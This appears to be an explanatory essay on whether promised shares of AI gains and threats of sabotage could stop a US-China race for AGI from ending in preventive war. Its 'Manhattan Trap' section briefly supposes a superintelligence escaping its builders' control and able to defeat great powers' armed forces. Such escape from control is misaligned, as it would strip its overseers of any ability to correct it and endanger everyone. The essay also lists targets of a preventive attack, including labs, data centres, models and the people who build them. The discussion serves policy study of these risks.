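# Promised Benefit Shares and Threats of Sabotage as Ways to Stabilize a Race for AGI Between States

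## Why states racing for AGI might strike first, and two ways to prevent it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments care about both because the first state to build them might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. A government that expects its rival to build them first therefore has a reason to speed up its own work, or to stop the rival by force. Two proposals aim to weaken those reasons. The first is for the leading state to promise a share of the gains to states that hold back. The second is for states to threaten to sabotage any project aimed at dominance.

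### What the winner might gain

Both proposals respond to the fear that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument that AGI could produce such a lead. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic and technological progress, and a state far ahead in wealth and technology could use them to gain military superiority.

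A state could move faster by automating AI research itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, "intelligence recursion". They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The weapons they imagine could eventually result include sensors that locate missile submarines, systems that track every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these might leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to strike back.

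### Racing, or attacking before the window closes

In this section, the leading state is the one closest to AGI, and the trailing state is a rival that could race, hold back or attack. If the trailing state believes the leader will gain a decisive advantage, waiting is dangerous, because an attack that is possible today may be hopeless once the leader's system works. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

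In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the research organisation RAND, writes that preventive attack is the most likely way for an AGI race to end in conflict. The targets he lists include labs, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Attackers could use methods ranging from missiles to cyberattacks, quiet sabotage and assassination. A leading state might also attack, to preserve its lead. But Mueller doubts that a trailing state would necessarily see a need to attack. China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, steal what research it can, and count on putting the technology to better use. Attacking American labs would then hurt China's own plans.

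China is currently the trailing state by most measures. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a leading Chinese model was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that the gap could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives six to seven months, and 13 to 14 if Chinese labs could not follow closely behind American ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but that figure indicates little about how many months China is behind.

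### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in a 1995 article, "Rationalist explanations for war", why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

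The AGI case fits this closely. Suppose the leading state promises that, if it is allowed to finish its project, it will leave the trailing state's territory, government and nuclear forces alone. The promise may be sincere, but once the leader holds a decisive advantage, no one can make it keep its word, and a later government may want more. The trailing state has to compare what it could get by fighting now, at today's balance of power, with what the leader would choose to leave it afterwards. If the coming loss of power looks worse than the harm of a war, attacking can be rational, even though both states would have done better under the bargain. Neither side need be malicious or misinformed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise find preventive war particularly plausible when a state's adversaries will not, or cannot, credibly commit in advance to not using AGI for domination.

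### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. In reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the premises of the argument for racing and asks what follows from them for the state that races. The argument has to assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, since otherwise there would be nothing to win. It also has to assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, since otherwise the rival would not be racing.

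An informed rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and may use force to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only a few ways around this. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the premise that states are informed. The project might stay secret, but that is implausible given how much power, construction, hardware and staff it needs. Or the rival might think its chances of winning are good enough that it need not risk a war. That requires a very close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Better security does not help much either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the project's work is left with force as its main option.

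If the premises hold, the winner is also more likely to lose control of what it has built. Rivals would have time to match or intervene against a gradual rise in capabilities, so a decisive advantage most plausibly comes from a very sudden jump. A sudden jump is also the hardest case for control, because methods that work on today's systems may fail on much stronger ones and there would be little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall, but they observe that a system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also destroy the state that made it. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country that the country has over its rivals, making a coup far easier.

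Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Verification can solve a trust dilemma by letting each state check that the other keeps to agreed limits.

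This seems right as a criticism of people who want to race and expect it to go well, but it is a weaker guide for a state that does not trust its rival, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese success as bad as losing control. Building then carries the smaller risk, and the United States builds. Holding back becomes better only when its estimate of the chance that China will build falls below 10 percent, so a lot depends on what could lower that estimate.

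The label "trust dilemma" also applies only if states would rather all abstain than be the only one with superintelligence. A government with the opposite preference is still in a prisoner's dilemma, however bad a two-sided race would be. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the dangers by cutting the value of a race between two states from 2 to 1, while leaving mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4 and being left behind at 0. Each state still does better by racing. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is also worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because war, loss of control and a coup all threaten a lone racer as well.

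### Whether a lead would be decisive

All of this assumes that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. There are good reasons to doubt that, and Fearon himself is among the sceptics. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that no one can rehearse. The defender can make it harder with decoys, random movement and command systems cut off from outside networks. Missile defence faces worse obstacles, and even a perfect system would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat.

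Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. Its population is 7 percent of the United States' and its economy is tiny, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom from AGI, however large, would not change that. He infers that China or the United States could resist coercion on vital matters even if only the other had AGI, and that extreme measures to avoid coming second are therefore hard to justify.

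Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt, that the leading state may not get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI improves in small steps, no single step has to be decisive. A state whose AI is at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A wide lead may be hard to gain, because catching up is easier than pushing ahead, and hard to keep, because AI companies cannot currently protect their models from theft by a determined state.

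The value of a lead depends heavily on how fast AI is progressing. A six-month lead may mean little at an ordinary pace, but at the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Fearon's argument is strongest if the threatened state has time to adapt its forces, and he grants that a one-sided jump in cyber capabilities could greatly help conventional military operations, at least for a while. But manufacturing new weapons and training armed forces to use them take time, even if designing the weapons does not. On balance, a decisive advantage looks possible but far from assured, and less likely against a state with well-protected nuclear forces than most advocates of racing suppose.

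That does not remove the danger of a first strike. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe AGI will do, whether or not they are right. If Beijing were wrongly convinced that an American project was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have the same reason to attack as if the threat were real. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival.

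### A promise and a threat

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harmful consequences other than failure. To protect AI projects from attack, for instance, a state can harden and disperse its data centres (denial) or threaten to retaliate (punishment). Mueller adds rewards as a third method, because a government deciding whether to attack compares attacking with the alternative, and improving the alternative makes attacking less attractive. He notes that desperation about the alternative helped drive Japan into a disastrous war in 1941.

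A benefit-sharing assurance is a promise to give another state part of the gains from advanced AI, in money, services or access, if it keeps to agreed limits. The leading state makes this promise to the trailing state, since the leader expects to have gains to share. The promise makes restraint more valuable to the trailing state. It differs from power-sharing, which gives another state control rights or capabilities that change the balance of power. Its obvious weakness is the commitment problem, because the largest payments would fall due after the leader has won, when it has little need of the trailing state's restraint.

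Hendrycks and colleagues use the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The regime is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion. A trailing state can threaten the leader's project, and a leader can threaten a trailing state that tries to leap ahead. The threat is mostly one of denial, because sabotage takes away what the racer hoped to gain. Unlike a promise, it addresses the commitment problem without requiring the trailing state to trust the leader to behave well after winning, because sabotage is meant to stop the leader from winning. But the plan keeps the peace through a readiness to attack, which is also what makes the race dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last forever, and hope it will give way to a slow, supervised development of superintelligence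 with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show where each remedy acts. In it, a trailing state is deciding whether to race while the leader carries on.

| Choice | Outcome | Chance | Value to the trailing state | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | The leader keeps everything | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Race | The trailing state wins | 30% | 100 | 30 |
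| Race | The trailing state loses | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Race | Catastrophe | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Racing is worth 30 + 5 + 0 = 35 and holding back is worth 10, so the state races, even though it will probably lose and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five.

The risk of catastrophe barely changes the result. If the state merely lost in the cases that now end in catastrophe, racing would be worth 37 instead of 35. If every loss became a catastrophe, racing would still be worth 30. This state rates coming second at only 10, not far above ruin, so warnings about danger will do little to dissuade it from racing. The example favors restraint by assuming that a state that holds back is safe from a catastrophe caused by the leader. It also leaves out the option of attacking the leader.

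A promise of shared benefits would raise the trailing state's payoff for holding back above 10, and a credible threat to sabotage its project would lower its chance of winning below 30 percent.

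## What a promise of shared benefits offers a trailing state

A trailing state has less to fear from losing the race, and less reason to gamble on winning it, if it expects to share in the wealth, medicine or protection that the leader's AI makes possible. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* quotes Bostrom's argument that AI developers and their backers have less motive to race the more they feel they would share fully in the benefits even if they lost.

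The promise also weakens a trailing state's motive to attack. If the state expects a share of the proceeds from the leader's AGI, wrecking the leader's data centres would destroy the source of that share.

### How large the offer must be, and how likely

The trailing state in the invented example values holding back at 10 and racing at 35. Suppose the leader offers a share that makes holding back worth 50 if the leader pays. If the leader does not pay, holding back is worth 10, as before. Let q be the chance of payment as the trailing state sees it. Holding back is then worth

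50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q

The offer works only if the trailing state puts the probability of getting its share, q, at 0.625 or higher. At 0.625, the offer is worth 35, the same as racing. A state that puts q at 0.5 values the offer at 30 and still races, although it would much prefer a certain 50. The leader's real intentions make no difference unless the trailing state believes in them.

A more generous offer can make up for some doubt about whether it will be honored. An offer worth 60 works at q = 0.5, and an offer worth 80 works at about q = 0.36. An offer worth less than 35 fails even if the trailing state is certain to receive it.

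The same calculation applies to an attack. Suppose attacking is worth 25 to the trailing state, because it would stop the leader but start a war. Holding back is better than attacking as long as q is above 0.375. Say the state accepts the offer when q is 0.7. If q later drops to 0.3 while the leader is close to finishing, it may be too late to race but not to attack. The trailing state therefore has to keep believing the promise for as long as an attack is possible, and any treaties or inspections that support the promise have to last that long too.

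*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) argues that sharing could make states less likely to race by making losing seem less harmful. If the commitment to share is credible, the recipient may gain more by cutting its own AI spending and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a risky, winner-takes-all contest. This is reasoning about incentives, and there are also strong incentives to race. A mathematical model from RAND, which weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

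Stopping a race is only one of the motives for sharing benefits that Dennis and colleagues consider. Governments and companies might also want to speed up growth in poorer countries, or to help those countries build and regulate AI for themselves. The motive affects who receives the most, because a scheme to prevent a race would favor the country best able to run one over the countries in greatest need, which a scheme to reduce poverty would put first.

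### What a leader could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a leader could share, following the stages of producing AI: the inputs (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, asks what the United States could offer other governments in exchange for agreements on who develops advanced AI and how. He compares this to the Marshall Plan, in which American aid rebuilt Western Europe and also won the United States allies and markets. He suggests that Washington might offer a competitor specialised defensive AI in return for a credible commitment to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American models. That would give the leader a more secure lead and more time for safety work.

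Justen sorts the possible benefits into four clusters. The first is money and resources, including direct aid, a percentage of the profits of an AI-driven index, energy, electricity grids, new medicines and places in lucrative investment funds. A government can easily tell whether it has received cash, and the giver cannot easily take it back. Dennis and colleagues point out that cash is also the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on anything. For the leader, this flexibility is a drawback because the recipient could spend the money on its own AI programme.

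The second cluster is access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This would be a real concession to China, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China off the list of countries where people could use their main AI systems. Justen describes many ways to limit what a recipient gets. The leader could:

- share a narrow system, built for medicine or supply chains, instead of a general one;
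- offer models one to three generations old;
- train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filter its answers;
- monitor use, slow it down, or limit how many copies run at once;
- provide access over the internet, which it can cut off, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself;
- lend computing power for running existing models but not for training new ones.

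Some of these limits make the offer less useful to a close follower than to a distant one. If Chinese models are six or seven months behind, an American model two generations old may be no better than what China already has. The offer would be worth more if American labs stopped releasing their best systems, because an older model could still be better than anything on the market.

The third cluster of benefits is participation. Other governments could add their own tests to those that American models must pass, send scientists to work on safety, receive regular progress reports, or join commissions on questions such as military automation. A trailing state might value the reports most, since they would give it some warning of a sudden advance. Most of these roles would give a government information or a chance to be heard, but not control.

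The fourth cluster is national security. The United States could offer protection, in extreme cases under its nuclear umbrella, as well as help against terrorism and better defences against missiles, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could also make verifiable commitments about its own systems, for example that it will not build certain offensive capabilities, or that its AI will refuse commands that threaten other states. This cluster may be the most valuable to a government that fears conquest more than poverty. Outside the four clusters, Justen mentions promises to avoid certain surveillance or trade practices, and assurances about how the United States would treat particular people, such as another country's party leaders.

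### When money is not enough

All these examples are meant to let the leader keep its lead, so Justen counts them as benefit-sharing. His examples of power-sharing are handing over the weights of a frontier model, sharing offensive military technology, and granting a veto over important decisions about AI. The line between the two is blurry. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can't take back starts to resemble power.

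Justen thinks a state may need to be offered power as well as wealth before it gives up its own AI programme. Suppose the United States offers China a generous share of the proceeds to stop developing extremely advanced AI. If the payments stop, China can restart its programme, but the longer it has waited, the further ahead the United States will be and the less restarting will help. Eventually the United States could keep the technology for itself and leave China, in Justen's words, "with little to show for its costly commitment". If China foresees this, it may refuse the deal, and in a tense period it may attack American data centres instead.

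Offering more money does little to address the risk of default, because a leader that can default on a small payment can default on a large one. Power-sharing helps because it improves the trailing state's position even if the leader defaults. In the numerical example, suppose China receives capabilities that raise its payoff under default from 10 to 20. Holding back is then worth 20 + 30q, and China would accept the offer if q is at least 0.5, instead of 0.625. If the capabilities raised that payoff to 35, China could accept without trusting the United States at all.

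But some kinds of power protect the trailing state better than others. A veto works only while the leader respects it, whereas model weights stay useful after relations break down. The trailing state could also use the weights to catch up, or pass them on to someone else, so the leader will be most reluctant to give the kinds of power that would best protect the other side.

### Why very large gains could make sharing cheap

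The case for expecting a leading state to be generous starts from diminishing returns, since an extra thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and little to a rich one. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply this to a world that superintelligence has made enormously rich. If one state became so wealthy that 0.1 percent of its GDP could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life, it would matter little whether the state gave 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, as long as it gave something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

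Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how much the world economy would have to grow for 5 percent of its output to fund a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For 7.6 billion people, that income would cost about $300 trillion a year, so output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on the measure. That takes about six doublings. At the historical pace, with output per person doubling about every 35 years, it would take two centuries, but they cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

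Diminishing returns also affect how states should treat risk. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked whether people would still fight over resources if they suddenly had a thousand times as many. A later essay with the same title compares different amounts of growth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. The table applies this scale to two states that start with equal resources, with each tenfold increase in a state's wealth worth one point.

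| Total resources | Gain from a 10% share | Gain from a 50% share | Gain from a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | −0.70 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times as large | −0.52 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 times as large | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.26 |

If total resources don't grow, one state can gain only at the other's expense, but if they grow a thousandfold, even a state that gets a tenth ends up 200 times richer than before. A state that tries to take 90 percent instead of settling for half may risk a conflict that leaves it where it started. If total resources grow by only half, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of conflict is above 59 percent. If they grow a thousandfold, an 8 percent chance is enough to make the attempt not worth the risk.

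The extra gain from taking 90 percent instead of half is the same 0.26 points in every row. Growth makes greed less attractive because a greedy state has more to lose. The essay suggests that logarithms understate the effect, because someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million.

On these assumptions, the promise in the earlier example could require the leader to give up very little. If keeping its current resources is worth 10 to a state, and winning 90 percent of total resources after they have grown a thousandfold is worth 100, then a share of about 1.4 percent of that larger total is worth 50. That share would make the trailing state 28 times richer than it is today.

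Bostrom and colleagues add a reason to make such promises early. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed decent share to a gamble on winning everything, so an agreement to share would work like insurance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a similar result for companies that pledge in advance to share very large profits. When no clear leader has emerged, such a pledge can often, in theory, make development fully safe and leave every firm better off on average. A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade, since it would be promising a share of its own gains without expecting to need a share of anyone else's.

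### When states care about relative position

A trailing state may still fear the leader even if the deal makes it 28 times richer than before. In the example, the two states began level, but after the deal the trailing state has only 1.4 percent of their combined wealth. The leader is about 70 times richer than the trailing state and could turn part of that wealth into weapons. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains: a state worried about its security cares about the other side's gains as well as its own. For such a state, the deal might be worse than having no AI boom at all.

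The essay concedes part of this. A rich world can keep a status ranking and still give everyone a high standard of living, but the desire for power over others remains a problem. On security, the essay claims that states can make themselves safe despite very unequal resources, but leaves a full treatment for later work. The claim is most plausible for nuclear powers. As Fearon's comparison with North Korea suggests, a poor state with a protected arsenal can be hard to invade, however rich its enemies are. If the trailing state trusts its arsenal to survive, it can treat AI mostly as a question of wealth, and a small share may satisfy it, but money will not reassure it if it thinks AI will make its arsenal useless.

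The assumption of diminishing returns is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that returns may diminish less in future. People today run out of time to enjoy what they buy, but if resources could buy more time, a second fortune might be worth nearly as much as the first. Bostrom and colleagues support diminishing returns to power by pointing out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. But people who rise to lead great powers may not share this preference.

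The argument from abundance therefore shows that a leader could afford to promise a large share of the benefits and would have little financial reason to break that promise. It does much less to show that a frightened trailing state would accept the offer.

### Side effects, and ways to limit them

An offer can also make the race worse. Justen lists several ways this could happen and admits he does not have answers to all of them, but he sees them as a reason to be careful rather than to drop the idea.

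A promise of shared benefits could lead states to speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. Take a state with a 10 percent chance of winning, a 70 percent chance of losing and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Using the same values as before, racing is worth 17 to it. If it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the promise will be kept, an offer worth 20 is enough to make it hold back. If it first builds up its programme until its chance of winning is 30 percent, racing is worth 35 and the offer has to be worth about 46, more than twice as much. A leader could weaken this incentive by fixing the formula early and basing it on something other than progress in AI, such as population. But such a formula may offer too little to the state whose restraint matters most.

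Shared technology may also spread beyond the recipient or help the recipient race. Each new point of access gives thieves another way in, and Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues warn that some forms of sharing could narrow the gap between states and draw a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose shared technology raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent and lowers its chance of losing to 40 percent. Racing would then be worth 44 instead of 35, and the same offer would work only if q were at least 0.85.

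In practice, the leader can share things that do little for a rival's own AI research, such as Justen's narrow, filtered and monitored models. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what customers do with shared computing power, and that future chips might have built-in limits, though these need much more research. But if the leader can cut off access at will, it can threaten to do so once the recipient's hospitals and ministries depend on the system. A sensible package might therefore combine revocable access with money or infrastructure that the leader can't take back.

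Dennis and colleagues describe another form of pressure, aimed at poorer countries. A leading state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. If it tried this on a serious rival, the restrictions would make coming second less valuable, so the rival would have more reason to race until the two sides reached a deal.

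States that get less may resent those that get more. For example, allies that have kept to the rules for years could see a rival receive a large reward for stopping something dangerous. Some benefits, even defensive ones, could also alarm neighbouring states. Justen warns that sharing missile defence could upset long-standing deterrence, because a nuclear-armed state with a good missile defence has less to fear from retaliation. He also worries that a very generous offer would show how important Washington thinks AI is. That seems a smaller problem, since American and Chinese leaders have both already called leadership in AI a national priority.

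A minimum share for every country would ease some of the resentment. Bostrom and colleagues argue that such a share is fair because even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk from superintelligence, so she should receive part of the benefit if it goes well. The leader could pay this minimum to every country, including those that were never going to race, and reserve additional benefits for states that accept limits on their programmes. If the gains are as large as Bostrom and colleagues imagine, the minimum would cost the leader a tiny part of its income.

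## Whether a promise to share can be believed

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that abandoning it is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible if others believe that the actor will follow through. A promise to share the gains from AI is hard to make credible because most of the payments fall due when the leader may no longer need the trailing state's restraint. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) counts this among the main obstacles to any treaty on advanced AI, since trailing states may expect the leader to go back on its promises as the gap widens.

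### When default starts to pay

Suppose the leader promises to give the trailing state 20 units of its benefits in total, and the trailing state stops its largest training runs in return. The leader has a selfish reason to keep its promise as long as the trailing state could hurt it by restarting its programme or attacking. The table uses invented numbers to compare that harm with what the leader still owes, both when the whole share is due at the end and when a quarter is due each year.

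| Time | Situation | Harm the trailing state could do | Still owed, one final payment | Still owed, yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | The two states are close | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 1 | The leader pulls ahead | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Year 2 | AI speeds up the leader's research, and restarting would no longer close the gap | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Year 3 | An attack is the trailing state's only remaining option | 6 | 20 | 5 |
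| Year 4 | The leader has a decisive strategic advantage | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The leader gains by defaulting once it owes more than the harm it would suffer for doing so. With a single final payment, that happens in year 2, well before the leader has a decisive advantage, so a trailing state that foresees this should refuse to sign. If the payments are yearly instead, the leader never gains by defaulting.

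But the yearly payments end just as AI starts to produce enormous gains, so the leader has to pay out of the wealth it has today. If it also promises a share of what it earns after year 4, it will owe money to a state that can no longer hurt it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes two problems that make a leading state's promise hard to believe. In the "power shift problem", the penalty for breaking the promise seems heavy to the state today but trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the "type shift problem", the state's intentions change, either because new people take office or because the same people find that dominance is within reach. The paper is about a promise not to threaten other states' survival, but both problems also apply to a promise to share benefits.

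The leading state should find it easier to keep a promise to share benefits than a promise not to conquer the trailing state. It may lose little by giving up a small share, whereas a ruthless government might see a great deal to gain from conquest. But the trailing state needs both promises, because a leader that can conquer it can also take back whatever it has shared.

### What a state can check and keep

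Some benefits require less trust than others. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen asks whether a benefit is tangible, meaning the recipient can tell when it has arrived, and whether the giver can easily revoke it. Cash is tangible and hard to revoke, at least if it isn't held in the leader's own banks. Access to a model over the internet is tangible but easy to revoke. Protection under the American nuclear umbrella is intangible, since the protected state only finds out whether the protection is real when someone attacks, and it is also easy to revoke.

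A percentage of future AI profits may be the hardest benefit to trust, because the recipient receives nothing up front and the leader can influence how much profit its companies report. Unfortunately, the argument from abundance relies on this kind of benefit.

### Reputation, treaties and inspectors

A government can build a reputation for keeping its word, and Justen suggests that the United States start now by making and keeping smaller promises about AI benefits. A state with a good track record has a reason not to default, because other states would be slower to trust it afterward. But this only matters to a state that still needs their trust. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seems to benefit. They doubt that reputation would stop mattering entirely, since a leader might prefer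 being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they don't think it is enough on its own to make a promise believable.

A treaty puts the promise in writing and defines what counts as a breach. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if states cannot shut down one another's AI infrastructure, the great powers would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. Those reputations are worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. A treaty therefore does little to bind a leader that would not keep its promise for the sake of its reputation.

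A sharing treaty can still make withdrawal harder to justify and require advance notice of it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A sharing treaty could therefore state that the parties expect AI to transform the balance of power. For withdrawal from a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months may be too short for a state relying on a promised share, because if research sped up tenfold, that period would bring more than three years of progress at the old rate.

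International inspectors, or experts from each side examining the other's projects, make it harder for the leader to break its promise in secret. They could check whether the leader is understating its AI profits, or whether the model it shares is as capable as it claims. They could also warn the trailing state that the leader is approaching a breakthrough, while there is still time to respond. But inspectors cannot force a leader to share if it openly refuses, and a leader with a decisive advantage could expel them.

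### Paying in stages

Justen also proposes that each side take small, reversible steps before larger ones. China, for example, might halt part of its frontier AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The ability to restart gives the trailing state leverage in the first years shown in the table. The leader could prolong that leverage by accepting limits on its own work too.

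Early payments are useful because the recipient keeps them, but they are weak evidence of the leader's intentions. An early payment is a sunk cost, which a state bears whatever it does later, and it shows sincerity only if an insincere government would refuse to make it. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive leader on its way to a decisive advantage would make the same early payments and wait. It expects to gain more than a peaceful leader if its project survives, so it has even more reason to avoid a preventive war. A trailing state should value an early payment for what it can do with the money, not as evidence that later payments will follow.

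### Escrow and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, the leader hands assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks the agreement, so default carries a penalty even if nobody cares about the leader's reputation. Justen suggests that the forfeited assets might go to the other side.

One of three difficulties Patell and Guest raise is when to return the assets, since a leading state could wait to get them back and then break its promise. They suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips indefinitely in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

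Another difficulty is that economic growth could make the deposit too small to matter. A deposit of $1 trillion would be enormous today, but it is less than 0.02 percent of a $6 quadrillion world economy, the size at which Bostrom and colleagues' universal basic income becomes affordable. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

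Finally, a leader with overwhelming military power could take the assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive advantage.

A penalty could also be automatic. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An accident could set off the switch's sensor, or an enemy could fool it. A missed payment is much easier to detect, so automatic penalties may suit benefit-sharing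 better than promises not to attack. But the leader could build new data centres without the switch, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

### Shared control of chips and models

Hardware could also enforce the agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor would verify what the chip is doing and could block computations that break agreed rules. Depending on the design, either the chip's owner or a group of states could change the rules.

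Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to make shared AI access much harder to revoke. The leader could install its model on protected chips in the recipient's own country. The recipient could then use the model privately, and the leader could not withdraw it. The recipient could not extract the model's weights or remove its safeguards, at least while the protection held. This arrangement would fall between providing access over the internet and handing over the weights.

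Shared hardware could also give the trailing state some power over the leader. Under one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, chips accept new rules only if all the major states sign them, so the leader cannot suddenly abandon the old rules. Under another, each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing power, which gives a trailing state leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. States could also develop all frontier AI in a joint project, using the chips to check that nobody was running a rival one.

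But a leader that makes its own chips could start producing unrestricted ones, although others would have some time to react. It might also find a secret way around the protection and then block any attempt to repair it. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop, and early versions may be less secure.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two states would stay in an agreement that limits AI development. They find that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement if winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and defecting first gives a 75 percent chance of winning.

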